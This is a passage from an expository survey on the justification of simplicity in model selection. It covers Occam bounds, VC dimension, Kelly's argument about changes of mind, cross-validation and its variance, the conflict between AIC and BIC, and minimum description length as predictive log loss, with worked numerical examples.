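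Fix a code for rules before seeing any data, and let L(h) be the length in bits of rule h's codeword. Suppose the m examples come independently from the same source as the future cases. If a rule has an error above ε, the chance that it gets all m examples right is less than

(1 − ε)^m ≤ e^(−εm).

Now choose ε separately for each rule so that this chance is at most δ × 2^−L(h). Solving e^(−εm) = δ × 2^−L(h) gives

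ε = (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m.

By Kraft's inequality, the numbers 2^−L(h) add up to at most 1. Therefore, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule that fits all the examples, including whichever one the learner chooses, has an error no greater than its own ε.

Suppose a 200-bit rule correctly classifies 10,000 examples, and we set δ = 0.05. L ln 2 is 138.6 and ln(1/δ) is 3.0, so the bound on the rule's error rate is 141.6/10,000, or about 1.4 percent. A rule that just lists the 10,000 labels needs about 10,000 bits, so its bound is about 69 percent, which is higher than the 50 percent error rate of random guessing.

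Blumer and his colleagues also wanted a method that a computer could run in reasonable time. Keinath-Esmail and Louis (2025), in *The Uses and Limitations of Occam Algorithms*, explain that finding the shortest rule that fits the data is computationally intractable for some kinds of rules. An "Occam algorithm" only has to find a fairly short one. The permitted length can grow with the number of examples, but more slowly than that number, so the bound still shrinks towards zero as examples accumulate.

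Nothing in the proof assumes that the world is simple. If no short rule fits the examples, the theorem just gives a weak bound.

### Long rules with short names

The proof doesn't assume that a rule with a short codeword is simple in any other sense, either. Before seeing the data, we could pick 2^200 rules that each need a program of a million bits, and number them with 200-bit codewords. If one of them then classified all 10,000 examples correctly, its bound would also be 1.4 percent. The bound holds because few rules can have short codewords and we assign the codewords in advance.

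Judea Pearl had already noticed this in a similar analysis published in 1978. Sterkenburg (2024), in *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, quotes Pearl's remark that "the role of simplicity was only incidental to the analysis". Cosma Shalizi's note *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* derives a similar bound for rules whose serial numbers are prime, and adds that a random set of the same density would work just as well.

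Pedro Domingos made the objection in 1999 as part of a wider attack on the idea that when two hypotheses fit the data equally well, the simpler one will probably predict better. As Sterkenburg reports, Domingos accepted that we can trust a rule from a small set if the rule fits the data and we chose the set before seeing them. But the theorem doesn't determine which small set to choose, and it takes some luck for a set chosen in advance to contain a rule that fits.

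In *PAC Learning and Occam's Razor* (2018) and a longer paper in 2020, Herrmann described an "Anti-Occam" algorithm that searches only the most complex rules for each length of input. He argued that it needs no more examples than an Occam algorithm, so if the original theorem justified preferring simple rules, his result would justify preferring complex ones. His algorithm works only if some of the complex rules are similar enough to the true rule to fit the data. He argued that Occam algorithms need a similar assumption, because nobody knows in advance that the true rule is among the short ones.

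Keinath-Esmail and Louis reply that the two algorithms aren't symmetric, because codewords have a minimum length but often no maximum, so there may be no "most complex" rules to search. An Occam algorithm can start with the shortest rules and allow longer ones until it reaches the true rule, so it doesn't need Herrmann's assumption. An Anti-Occam algorithm could include the true rule by searching every rule above a certain length, but almost all rules are long, so it would have to search almost all of them. There are 2^(2^20) ways to classify 20-bit strings. The counting argument requires more than 70 million examples to guarantee an error below 1 percent when searching nearly all of these, but only about a million different strings exist.

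This is a good reply to Herrmann's algorithm, but it doesn't solve the original problem. Any infinite list of rules has a first item and no last one, so we could work down a list that puts convoluted rules first and still reach the true rule eventually. Keinath-Esmail and Louis largely agree. They say that other measures with a lower limit could replace description length, and that the theorem gives no reason to think simple rules are more credible. They regard the grander remarks in the 1987 paper as "decorative prose" and defend Occam algorithms as a practical way to organise a search when we know little about the problem.

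### Simple classes instead of simple rules

Sterkenburg also accepts that the theory doesn't favour simple individual rules. He defends a preference for simple *classes* of rules, because we can measure the simplicity of a class without choosing a code. The measure comes from Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. If a class contains a rule for every way of labelling a set of points as positive or negative, it can fit anything we might observe at those points. The class's VC dimension is the size of the largest set for which this is possible.

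For example, rules of the form "positive if x is above t" have a VC dimension of 1. They can label a single point either way, but they can't make the lower of two points positive and the higher negative. Rules based on the sign of sin(ax) also have one parameter, but their VC dimension is infinite, because they can label some arbitrarily large sets of points in every possible way as a varies. Like NML, VC dimension depends on how many patterns a class can fit, and the number of parameters can be a poor guide to that.

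If a class of rules has a finite VC dimension, it is guaranteed that with a large enough sample, every rule in the class will probably have about the same error on the examples as on new cases, whatever source the data come from. A lower dimension means that fewer examples are enough, while an infinite one gives no such guarantee. Sterkenburg uses this in a means-ends argument that we have to use a simple class if we want this kind of reliability, whether or not we think the world is simple.

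The guarantee is only that we will probably find a rule close to the best one in the class. A class with a single rule has a VC dimension of zero and meets this guarantee perfectly, but the rule may be terrible. So we have to use what we already know about the problem to decide how small the class can be, and sometimes we know too little to choose a class small enough for a useful guarantee.

In a 2025 sequel to *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg extends the argument to such cases. He considers structural risk minimisation, which arranges many classes in a sequence, scores each rule by its error on the examples plus a penalty that grows with the VC dimension of its class, and chooses the rule with the lowest score. An obvious objection is that this works well only if the best rule is in one of the early classes. The philosopher John Norton argues along these lines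 that a preference for simplicity is a stand-in for assumptions about the facts.

Sterkenburg replies that we can gain much more than we lose by using the method. Suppose there are 100 classes, each containing the one before, with VC dimensions from 1 to 100. If we search the largest class directly, the margin of error with m examples and δ = 0.05 is √((100 + ln 20)/m), up to a constant factor. If we use the sequence and the best rule is in class n, the margin is √((n + ln 100 + ln 20)/m). The extra ln 100 comes from considering 100 classes separately.

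With 10,000 examples and the constant set to 1, the direct search has a margin of 10.1 percent. The sequence reduces this to 5.7 percent if the best rule is in class 25, and raises it to 10.4 percent if the best rule appears only in class 100. The sequence gives a smaller margin than the direct search for 95 of the 100 classes. We can use the sequence without believing that the best rule comes early, because it can reduce the margin by much more than it can increase it.

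This doesn't help much if we are unlucky and a margin of 10 percent was already too wide. Sterkenburg adds that we will usually have some warning. The error of a rule picked from an early class on the examples is a good guide to its real error, while a pick from a late class suggests that we chose the wrong sequence and should start again.

The reply works better against Norton than against Domingos. We still have to choose the sequence. One that begins with a small class of convoluted rules has the same margins as one that begins with an equally small class of familiar rules. The argument supports trying small classes first, but it doesn't determine which rules to put in them. Sterkenburg also concedes that modern neural networks often predict well with extremely complex classes and no explicit penalty, which this theory doesn't explain.

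### Fewer changes of mind

These guarantees all concern prediction error. Kelly objects that scientists often want the true theory, which isn't always the one that predicts best from scarce data. He therefore asks how simplicity could help us find the truth if we don't assume that the truth is simple.

His main example is a machine that emits a finite number of particles at irregular times. Nothing indicates when it has finished, and the task is to say how many it will emit in total. Ockham's advice is to answer with the number seen so far.

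Suppose two particles have appeared. Anyone using a method that is guaranteed to reach the truth eventually must at some point answer "two", in case no more appear. If a third particle then appears, they have to change their answer, and the same can happen with every later particle. So even the best method may require one change of answer per particle, and Ockham's method never requires more than that.

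Suppose a scientist who has seen two particles guesses "three". If no third particle appears for long enough, she has to switch to "two", because otherwise she would never reach the truth if there were only two. If a third particle then appears, she has to return to "three". She has changed her answer twice where a follower of Ockham would have changed it once, and the machine can still force all the later changes on her.

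Kelly compares Ockham's advice to that of a local who sends every lost driver to the highway. The advice spares drivers a U-turn, even though the local doesn't know where they are going. He extends the argument to problems such as choosing the degree of a polynomial, where a small coefficient can go undetected until the sample is large, just as a particle can appear late. But he doesn't think the argument supports a preference for short programs when the truth could be any computable function, so it doesn't justify Solomonoff's prior.

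The argument is about the worst case. If a third and last particle arrives before the scientist gives up on "three", she never has to change her guess, while a follower of Ockham who answered "two" does. Kelly says explicitly that his argument doesn't imply that the simplest theory compatible with the data is true. It also provides no rule for when to commit to an answer. He doesn't count a move from no opinion to a definite one as a reversal, so waiting another year adds no reversals. For a coin that has landed heads 60 times in 100, his approach suggests starting with the fair-coin model, but it doesn't determine whether 60 heads are enough to give that model up.

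## The case for choosing by performance on held-out data

The guarantees for short rules and simple classes require someone to decide in advance which rules get short codewords or which classes to try first. Advocates of held-out testing argue that this decision is unnecessary because, if we want a model that predicts new cases well, we can test which candidate does.

O'Connell and Speiser (2026), in *A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance*, trace the most common form of cross-validation to papers that Stone and Geisser published in 1974 and 1975. K-fold cross-validation splits the data into K equal parts and uses each part once as the test set, so leave-one-out is the version with one observation per part. Their theory covers any procedure that turns data into predictions, including neural networks, and doesn't require anyone to count the procedure's parameters or choose a code for them.

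### Testing one rule and testing a million

The Occam bound, (L(h) ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/m, was 1.4 percent for a 200-bit rule that fitted 10,000 examples. The formula includes L(h) because the learner picks the rule after seeing the examples, so the bound has to hold for every rule at once.

Suppose instead that we choose a rule first and then test it on 10,000 new examples. Only one rule now has a chance to do well by luck, so the L(h) term disappears. If the rule makes no mistakes, we can be 95 percent confident that its error rate is below 3.0/10,000, or 0.03 percent. In general, its test error rate has at least a 95 percent chance of being within 1.4 percentage points of its true error rate. Both bounds are the same for a million-bit rule as for a 200-bit rule.

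The best argument for held-out testing is that it estimates what we care about, which is how well a model performs on new data, and does so equally well for simple and complicated models. The drawback is that we can't use the 10,000 held-out examples for fitting. Cross-validation reduces this loss by using every example for both fitting and testing, though this makes the uncertainty of the result harder to calculate.

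The L(h) term returns if we test many rules on the same examples and keep the best one. With a million rules, we add ln 1,000,000, or 13.8, to the numerator, as if each rule had a 20-bit codeword. The bound for a rule with no mistakes rises to 0.17 percent, which is still low. With 2^200 rules, it would return to 1.4 percent. So held-out testing can work without a measure of simplicity only if the number of candidates is small enough for the size of the test set.

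### Simplicity as a means to predictive accuracy

In 1994 the philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober used this way of thinking to explain why simplicity matters in science at all. Dowe, Gardner and Oppy (2006), in *Bayes not Bust!*, describe their argument before attacking it. Forster and Sober took the goal to be predictive accuracy, meaning how well a fitted model predicts fresh data from the same source. Simplicity matters only as a means to that goal, and the Akaike information criterion (AIC) measures how much it matters. AIC selects the model with the smallest value of

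−2 ln P(D | best-fitting parameters) + 2k

where k is the number of adjustable parameters. Dividing by two and converting to bits gives the familiar code length for the data plus a penalty of 1.44 bits per parameter.

A simple case shows where the penalty comes from. Suppose we estimate the unknown mean of n measurements, which have normally distributed noise of variance 1, by their average. The average minimizes the total squared distance to these measurements, so its total is lower than the true mean's, by 1 on average. For n fresh measurements, its total is higher than the true mean's, again by 1 on average. The fit to the old data therefore underestimates the total squared error on fresh data by 2 on average, which is equivalent to 1.44 bits of log loss. Akaike showed in 1973 that, for large samples, roughly the same correction applies to each parameter in a wide range of models.

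For 60 heads in 100 tosses, AIC gives the unknown-bias model a score of 97.1 + 1.44, or 98.5 bits. Leave-one-out gave 98.6. The scores are close because the two methods are equivalent in large samples, as Stone proved in 1977.

If Forster and Sober are right, we penalise a parameter only because fitting it to the data makes the model look more accurate than it is. We would not penalise a law with no adjustable parameters, however complicated its formula, and we would have no reason to believe a simple law more strongly than a complicated one before seeing any data.

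### Predicting new data and finding their source

Dowe and colleagues defend minimum message length (MML), a Bayesian relative of MDL that Chris Wallace developed. They argue that AIC doesn't always achieve predictive accuracy, and that predictive accuracy isn't the only sensible goal.

Their main example is a problem that Jerzy Neyman and Elizabeth Scott posed in 1948. Suppose we weigh many objects twice each and want to know the variance σ² of the scale's errors. Maximum likelihood, which AIC uses to fit parameters, estimates each weight by the average of its two readings. Each average lies midway between its readings, so the readings look more accurate than they are. As we weigh more objects, the estimated variance converges on σ²/2, while the MML estimate converges on σ².

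The best estimate for prediction is different again. A third reading of an object differs from the average of the first two because both the reading and the average contain errors. The variance of that difference is σ² + σ²/2, so someone forecasting third readings should use 1.5σ², even though this overstates the variance of the scale's own errors. Dowe and colleagues conclude that inferring the source of the data and predicting new data are separate goals, both legitimate.

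The example is a problem for the claim that AIC generally leads to accurate predictions, because σ²/2 is too small for either purpose. Held-out testing would soon reveal the mistake, since third readings would land much further from the averages than the model predicts.

Dowe and colleagues also report tests in which Wallace fitted polynomials of degree up to 20 to noisy samples from known curves. In 1,000 trials with only ten points each, AIC often chose polynomials with too many terms and predicted the curve much less accurately than MML. The two methods did about equally well only when the noise was low and the sample was large. Wallace was testing his own method, but he scored it by predictive error, the standard Forster and Sober proposed. AIC's penalty is a large-sample approximation, so its failure with ten points is unsurprising and is mainly evidence against using it as a shortcut.

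### What the held-out data have to be like

Cross-validation doesn't assume that any candidate model is true, but it does assume that the data in hand resemble future data. Vehtari, Simpson, Yao and Gelman defend leave-one-out in *Limitations of "Limitations of Bayesian leave-one-out cross-validation for model selection"*, but they warn that this assumption is especially risky when some events are rare.

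If a machine fails once in 1,000 uses, a record of 100 uses will contain no failures about 90 percent of the time. On such a record, a model in which the machine never fails gets a perfect score in leave-one-out cross-validation, because it predicts every held-out use with certainty. The model's log loss will become infinite the first time the machine fails.

The held-out cases also have to be independent of the training cases, apart from any dependence the model itself describes. If a hospital has ten scans of each patient and we hold out single scans, a model can score well by recognising patients from the training set, so its score would be a poor guide to how it will do on new patients. The usual remedy is to hold out all of a patient's scans together. For data with a structure in time or space, Vehtari and colleagues likewise recommend holding out carefully chosen blocks. Someone has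 to know about the structure to choose the blocks, and it may not be apparent from the scores alone.

MDL has little advantage here, because the Occam bound also assumes that examples come independently from the same source as future cases. Solomonoff's bound, however, holds for any sequence. Testing alone has the further limit that it can't choose between two models that agree on all the held-out data, even if they disagree about everything else.

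### Noisy scores

With 60 heads in 100 tosses, leave-one-out favoured the biased coin by 1.4 bits. Each head added 0.25 bits to that lead, and each tail subtracted 0.34. The spread of these values implies a standard error of about 2.9 bits, twice the lead.

Vehtari and colleagues would therefore not choose either model. They reject basing the decision on any single number, and say that analysts should always consider a leave-one-out score together with its uncertainty. If neither model is clearly better, they recommend averaging the two or building a larger model that includes both. They also suggest plotting the difference in score for each observation, which can reveal the cases that one model predicts badly.

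The uncertainty is hard to estimate. Analysts have used a normal approximation for it since at least the 1980s, but Aki Vehtari (2020), in *more limitations of cross validation and actionable recommendations*, was surprised to find little theoretical work on whether the approximation is valid.

Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, show that the standard confidence intervals for cross-validation's error estimates can be much too narrow. They simulated 90 observations with 1,000 features each, only four of which helped to predict the outcome. The 90 percent intervals for the error rate missed the true value 31 percent of the time instead of the intended 10 percent, and needed to be about 1.6 times as wide. The usual formula treats the errors on different held-out points as independent, but each point also helps to train the models that predict the others. They propose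 a nested version of cross-validation that estimates the uncertainty from many extra splits, and its intervals came close to the intended coverage in many of their examples.

O'Connell and Speiser divide the variance of a cross-validation score into a part from the sample and a part from splitting it at random. K-fold cross-validation largely avoids the variance from splitting because it tests every observation equally often. Under fairly mild conditions, leave-one-out has the lowest variance of any K-fold scheme. No way of splitting removes the variance from the sample, which is the main problem when the sample is small.

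Comparisons of similar models can be unreliable even with a lot of data. In *The Relative Instability of Model Comparison with Cross-validation*, Bayle, Janson and Mackey (2025) compared two fits of the Lasso, a form of linear regression that sets weak coefficients to exactly zero. The fits used slightly different penalties on simulated data sets of 100 to 100,000 observations. Standard confidence intervals were accurate for the error of a single fit but much too narrow for the difference in error between the two, and more data didn't help. As the sample grows, the two fits become more alike, so the difference shrinks. The effect of replacing one training point also shrinks, but not fast enough to become negligible relative to that difference. Comparisons of ridge regressions, which shrink coefficients without setting any to zero, were stable in the same simulations.

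When two models are this similar, choosing the wrong one usually makes predictions only slightly worse. But a researcher may wrongly report a tiny improvement as established.

### Overfitting the test

Suppose 1,000 classifiers guess at random on the same 100 test cases. The best will typically get about 66 percent right, compared with about 51.6 percent if there are 10,000 cases. A larger test set helps a lot, but the best score is still higher than that classifier's true accuracy of 50 percent.

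Cawley and Talbot show the same thing with a realistic method in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They generated 1,000 samples of 64 points from a two-class problem and trained a flexible classifier on each. An optimiser then adjusted the classifier's settings, such as how much weight to give each input, to reduce its four-fold cross-validation error. On average, that error fell throughout the 100 steps, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then began to rise.

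The optimiser had started to fit chance patterns in the small samples. The classifier itself was suited to the problem. With 4,096 training points and settings tuned on the true error, it was wrong 12.5 percent of the time, when the best possible error rate was about 12.4 percent.

Cawley and Talbot found that, on a set of standard benchmarks, this effect was often as large as the differences between learning algorithms that researchers were trying to measure. They recommend repeating the whole selection process inside each round of cross-validation and testing the result on data not used in that process. They also note that optimising the marginal likelihood can cause the same kind of overfitting. Switching from validation to a Bayesian measure of simplicity therefore doesn't remove the problem when there are many settings to tune.

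### A score for the procedure or for the model

People who run cross-validation usually want to know how well the model fitted to all the data will predict. Bates and colleagues show that the score estimates that model's error less well than it estimates the average error of models that the same procedure would produce from other samples of the same size.

They prove this for ordinary linear regression with normal noise. For given x-values, the cross-validation score depends only on the gaps between the observed points and the fitted line, while the true future error depends only on the fitted coefficients. By a classical result, the gaps and the coefficients are independent. So if two laboratories measure the same quantity at the same x-values but get different noise, the first laboratory's cross-validation score is no better a guide to the accuracy of its own line than the second laboratory's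 score.

The distinction between how well a procedure performs on average and how well the particular model it produced performs hardly matters when there are many observations per parameter, because all the models the procedure might produce are then about equally good. It matters more when the number of parameters is a sizeable fraction of the number of observations. Choosing by cross-validation then means trusting a procedure because it performs well on average. To check the particular model, we need separate test data, and we mustn't refit the model after the test.

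### Unlimited evidence and limited support

Most of those failures can be addressed with more data or more careful testing. A more basic objection applies even when data are unlimited and perfect. In *Limitations of Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation for Model Selection*, Gronau and Wagenmakers (2018) compare a general law, such as "all ravens are black", with a model in which the proportion of black ravens is unknown and has a uniform prior. In their example, every raven observed is black.

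After 100 black ravens, we leave out each one in turn and predict it from the other 99. The law gives the missing raven a probability of 1, and the rival, by Laplace's rule, gives it 100/101. The rival's probabilities multiply to 0.37 over all 100 ravens, so the law is ahead by 2.7 to 1. After a million ravens, each of the rival's probabilities is much closer to 1, but there are a million of them to multiply, so the law is still ahead by only 2.7 to 1. The odds never exceed e, or about 2.72, so if we turn them into weights, the law's weight never rises above about 73 percent.

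With the marginal likelihood, by contrast, the odds in favour of the law are 101 to 1 after 100 black ravens in a row and about a million to one after a million, because the rival gives n black ravens in a row a probability of 1/(n + 1).

Gronau and Wagenmakers find the same limit of 2.72 for a coin that lands heads exactly half the time and for measurements that average exactly zero. With some priors, adding data that agree perfectly with the simple model even reduces its lead. They explain that leave-one-out gives both models all the other data before each prediction. This helps the flexible model, which adjusts its predictions to the data, but not the simple one.

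Vehtari and colleagues reply that they don't recommend using leave-one-out weights in this way. They prefer stacking, which chooses the weights whose combined forecast does best in leave-one-out cross-validation. In the raven example, stacking gives the law all the weight, however many ravens there are. They concede that this has its own problem, since a law with very rare exceptions would often produce the same data and get the same weight.

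Their more important reply is that the objection assumes one of the candidate models is true, which they think is almost never so in practice. Even if the simple model is true, they see little difference between reporting that a coin is fair and reporting that its probability of heads is unknown but very close to one half. They usually prefer the larger model for prediction, provided it has sensible priors and passes checks against the data, because it is less likely to understate uncertainty. They quote the statistician Radford Neal, who argued that when a simple model beats a complex one on a complicated problem, we should look for a better complex model.

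Gronau and Wagenmakers's *Rejoinder* (2019) turns the disagreement into one about goals. They argue that psychologists build models to find out which theory of the mind is right, and that predictive success is a means to that end. In a test of extrasensory perception, for example, whether the success rate is exactly one half or only very close to it may make no practical difference but matter a great deal for theory. They also deny that Bayesian comparison requires one of the candidate models to be true, since the probabilities only rank the candidates against each other. A prior over parameter values likewise doesn't require any of those values to be exactly right.

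They also object to stacking. Divide the possible biases of a coin into three ranges, below 0.25, from 0.25 to 0.75, and above 0.75, and treat each range as a model. After 10 heads in 20 tosses, Bayesian averaging gives the middle range a probability of 99 percent. Stacking gives it no weight and splits the weight equally between the outer ranges. When we leave out a head and predict it from the other 9 heads and 10 tails, the middle model gives heads a probability slightly below one half. An equal mixture of the two outer models happens to come closer to one half. The mixture forecasts the next toss well, but it excludes the range where the coin's bias very probably lies.

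The reply by Vehtari and colleagues answers the objection if we only want predictions, but leave-one-out is still the wrong method for finding out whether a law holds exactly.

### Why more data can make the choice worse

Jun Shao showed in 1993 that cross-validation can find the true linear model if the test set takes up a growing share of the data. This may seem backwards, since it means that most of the data eventually go to testing. Yang (2008), in *Understanding the Literature on Model Selection and Model Combination*, illustrates the reason with a simulation. One classifier used two informative measurements, and the other used the same two plus a third that was pure noise. Yang recorded how often a single split into training and test data favoured the better classifier, the one without the noise:

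| Observations | Extra data split evenly | 70 percent for testing | Test share rising from 70 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 83.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% |
| 300 | 82.5% | 89.2% | 91.2% |
| 500 | 80.3% | 86.8% | 92.2% |
| 700 | 76.8% | 88.2% | 93.6% |
| 900 | 77.2% | 88.0% | 97.6% |

With more training data, the second classifier learns to ignore the useless measurement, and the two become almost identical. Telling them apart then takes a disproportionately large test set. But reserving so much data for testing is only good advice for identifying the better classifier. Yang says leave-one-out typically works best for estimating prediction error or choosing a model to predict with.

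### The conflict between AIC and BIC

AIC and BIC conflict in the same way, as an example with a single parameter shows. Given n measurements with noise of variance 1, we can compare a model in which the mean is zero with one in which it is unknown. AIC picks the larger model if n times the squared sample average exceeds 2, while BIC picks it if that quantity exceeds ln n.

If the mean is zero, AIC wrongly picks the larger model 16 percent of the time, however large the sample, so it isn't consistent. BIC is consistent because its threshold rises with the sample size, so its chance of making this mistake shrinks to zero.

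But a high threshold also makes BIC miss small effects. If the true mean is just too small to detect reliably, BIC will often set it to zero and predict worse than the sample average would. The last two columns below give the largest average squared error in estimating the mean, across all possible true means, as a multiple of 1/n, the error from always using the sample average.

| Measurements | AIC picks larger model when mean is zero | BIC picks larger model when mean is zero | AIC, worst-case error | BIC, worst-case error |
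|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 3.2% | 1.65 | 2.8 |
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.24% | 1.65 | 5.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 16% | 0.02% | 1.65 | 7.7 |

AIC's worst-case error stays within a fixed multiple of 1/n, which is the fastest possible rate (minimax-rate optimality). BIC's worst-case error keeps growing relative to 1/n.

Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that no selection rule can combine the two advantages, even if its penalty depends on the data. To be consistent, a rule must require ever stronger evidence for the extra parameter as the sample grows, or its rate of false alarms won't fall to zero. But some real effect will then always be just too weak to meet that requirement, and the error from missing it grows relative to 1/n. Averaging the models, as Bayesians often do, doesn't avoid the conflict either.

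The theorem is about the worst case, which changes as data accumulate. In the table, the worst case is a true mean of about 0.23 for 100 measurements and about 0.03 for 10,000. If the true mean stays at 0.23, BIC will soon detect it and predict as well as AIC. So the theorem doesn't imply that BIC predicts badly forever in any particular problem of this kind.

If none of the candidate models is true, the larger of two models may predict better without ever fitting the data much better than the smaller one. *Counterexamples to Parsimony and BIC* gives examples in which BIC, and every other criterion whose penalty per parameter grows without limit as the sample grows, becomes almost certain to choose the worse predictor.

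AIC also does better when the truth is too complicated for any model on the list, as with the polynomials fitted to y = exp(x). There, AIC switches on average from a parabola to a cubic at about the sample size where the cubic starts to predict better, while BIC's penalty delays the switch until the sample is about seven times as large.

Which criterion to use therefore depends partly on whether one of the candidates is true, and the data can provide some evidence about that. *Parametric or nonparametric?* (2012) proposes an index for distinguishing the two situations and choosing BIC or AIC accordingly. If the index is right, the combined rule predicts as efficiently as the better criterion for that situation. The switch distribution, a prequential method discussed in the next section, is another attempt to combine most of the advantages of both criteria. Neither method contradicts Yang's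 theorem, because at every sample size some effects are still too small to detect reliably but large enough to matter for prediction.

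## The case that description length is itself a predictive score

In 1984, Jorma Rissanen and the statistician Philip Dawid pointed out that compressing data and predicting them are the same task under log loss, although both sides of the argument over AIC and BIC treat them as different. The number of bits a code needs for a data set equals the total log loss of a forecaster who predicts the observations one by one. If so, anyone who picks the model with the shortest description is picking the one that predicted best.

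### The chain rule

The proof is the chain rule of probability. The probability of a sequence is the probability of its first item, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on:

P(x1, …, xn) = P(x1) × P(x2 | x1) × … × P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

Taking −log2 of both sides turns the product into a sum:

−log2 P(x1, …, xn) = −log2 P(x1) − log2 P(x2 | x1) − … − log2 P(xn | x1, …, xn−1)

The left side is the code length of the data. Each term on the right is the log loss of predicting one observation from the earlier ones. The equation holds for every sequence and every probability distribution, even one unrelated to how the data arose.

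Suppose a coin lands heads, heads, tails. Averaging over a uniform prior on the bias gives this sequence a probability of 1/12, which corresponds to a code length of 3.58 bits. Laplace's rule gives the three results probabilities of 1/2, 2/3 and 1/4 in turn, which also multiply to 1/12. Its losses are 1, 0.58 and 2 bits, which add up to the same 3.58 bits.

Predictions also define a code. Giving a probability for each observation before seeing it determines a probability for every complete sequence, and therefore a code. *An Introduction to Compression-Based Machine Learning* (Hurwitz, Raff and Nicholas, 2026) describes programs that compress text this way, by predicting the next symbol and using fewer bits for more probable symbols. In September 2026, the best entry on a public benchmark reduced a gigabyte of Wikipedia to about 97 megabytes, including the program itself, compared with about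 323 megabytes for the widely used program gzip.

Grünwald and Roos therefore see MDL as close in spirit to leave-one-out cross-validation, except that MDL predicts each observation only from earlier ones. But the equation applies to a single distribution, and a model is a family of distributions, so we have to choose a forecaster to represent the model. Averaging over a prior is one choice. NML is another, but its predictions depend on how many observations there will be. An NML code designed for two coin tosses gives two heads a probability of 0.4, while one designed for three tosses gives heads on the first two a probability of 0.397.

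A forecaster can also predict each observation with the hypothesis that best fits the earlier observations. This can add many bits to the description length if the data are noisier than the model assumes. For a model with one parameter, learning the parameter from n observations adds an expected (1/2) log2 n bits multiplied by the ratio of the real variance to the variance under the model. If the real variance is four times the variance under the model, learning adds four times as many bits as when the two are equal.

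Dawid also recommended prequential scoring with other loss functions, where the total is no longer a code length. One of his principles was to judge forecasters only by the forecasts they actually made. Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, point out that leave-one-out cross-validation breaks this rule because it requires, for example, a forecast for Tuesday that uses Wednesday's data. A weather service may have no way to run its programs like that.

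### Cross-validation with every possible test set

Many data sets have no natural order. For these, Fong and Holmes (2019) show in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation* that predicting the data points in any sequence gives the same description length, and that the description length is a kind of cross-validation.

Leave-p-out cross-validation holds back p observations, fits the model to the rest, and repeats this for every possible choice of the p. Its score is the average loss per held-out observation. Fong and Holmes prove that if a model gives the data the same probability in any order, then

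−log2 (marginal likelihood) = leave-1-out loss + leave-2-out loss + … + leave-n-out loss.

Averaging the sequential losses over all possible orders of the data doesn't change their total, because the total is the same for every order. In a random order, the forecaster predicts observation i from a random set of i − 1 others, so the average loss at that step is the leave-p-out loss with p = n − i + 1. In *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, Porta Mana (2019) derives a similar result using only leave-one-out scores, averaged over all subsets of the data.

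For the coin with 60 heads in 100 tosses, the unknown-bias model with a uniform prior has an average loss of 0.985 bits on the remaining toss after training on 99, compared with 1 bit for the fair-coin model. After training on one toss, its average loss is 1.07 bits, because a single head moves its forecast probability of heads from 1/2 to 2/3. It matches the fair-coin model after about 30 training tosses.

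Leave-one-out multiplies the figure for 99 training tosses by 100, which gives 98.5 bits. The description length adds up the figures for training sets of every size from 0 to 99 tosses, which gives 100.1 bits. So both methods test the model on data it hasn't seen, but they differ in how much training it gets before each test.

### How much early predictions should count

Suppose that 30 of the 60 heads came in the first 50 tosses and 30 in the last 50. All figures are in bits:

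| | First 50 tosses | Last 50 tosses | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Unknown bias, uniform prior | 51.1 | 49.0 | 100.1 |
| Bias fixed at 0.6 from the start | 48.5 | 48.5 | 97.1 |

In the first half of the tosses, the unknown-bias model needs 2.5 more bits than a model with the bias fixed at 0.6. In the second half, it needs only 0.5 more. It does worse than the fair-coin model overall, but beats it by 1 bit if we treat the first half as training data and score only the second. If we average over all orders of the tosses, we need to leave out only the first three predictions for the unknown-bias model to come out narrowly ahead.

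Early predictions depend mostly on the prior. Fong and Holmes note that a tenth of the terms in the sum come from predictions that use, on average, less than 5 percent of the data. One term uses no data. A vague prior makes these predictions very bad, even if the model soon predicts well.

Fong and Holmes show this by fitting a constant, a line and a parabola to 100 noisy points from a straight line. With a prior variance of 1 on the slope, the line beats the constant by 3.7 bits. With a variance of 10,000, it loses by 2.9 bits, although 100 points are plenty to estimate the slope under either prior. They suggest scoring the models only after training them on some of the points. With at least 10 training points, the line wins by 4.4 bits under the first prior and 4.2 under the second (after rescaling to 100 points).

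The same thing happened with 332 records from a standard diabetes data set. Making the prior vaguer changed whether the marginal likelihood favored the model that used family history to predict the disease, though the estimated effect of family history hardly changed. With a training phase, the vaguer prior did not change which model was favored.

*Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues, 2022) makes a similar proposal for machine learning. Its conditional marginal likelihood is the probability a model gives to observations m to n after learning from the first m − 1. In code lengths, this means leaving out the first m − 1 terms of the sum. With m = 51 in the coin example, the unknown bias scores 49.0 bits and the fair coin 50. If we average over all orders of the data, raising m from 1 to n takes the score from the full description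 length to the leave-one-out loss.

Lotfi and colleagues argue that the full and conditional versions suit different purposes. The full marginal likelihood tests a theory together with its prior. They think this is right for comparing general relativity with its rivals on the orbit of Mercury, since general relativity allowed hardly any other orbit and should get credit for that. But someone choosing a neural network wants to know how well it will predict after training, and bad predictions made after only a few examples have little bearing on that. In their experiments, the conditional version was the better guide to performance on new data.

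Leaving the training phase out of the score can remove most of the evidence for a law, as the raven example from the debate over leave-one-out shows. With the full marginal likelihood, the law that all ravens are black leads its rival by n + 1 to 1 after n black ravens. If we always use the first tenth of the ravens for training, the lead can never exceed 10 to 1, however many ravens we see. If we use half, it can never exceed 2 to 1. The law gains most of its lead early, when the rival still assigns a substantial probability to the next raven not being black, and the training phase leaves out those predictions. The lead can still grow without limit if the training phase has a fixed length, such as 10 ravens.

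So the early predictions matter if we want to know whether a law holds, but they are mostly a nuisance if we just want to use the trained model, and the chain rule doesn't determine which of these goals we have.

### Switching models partway through

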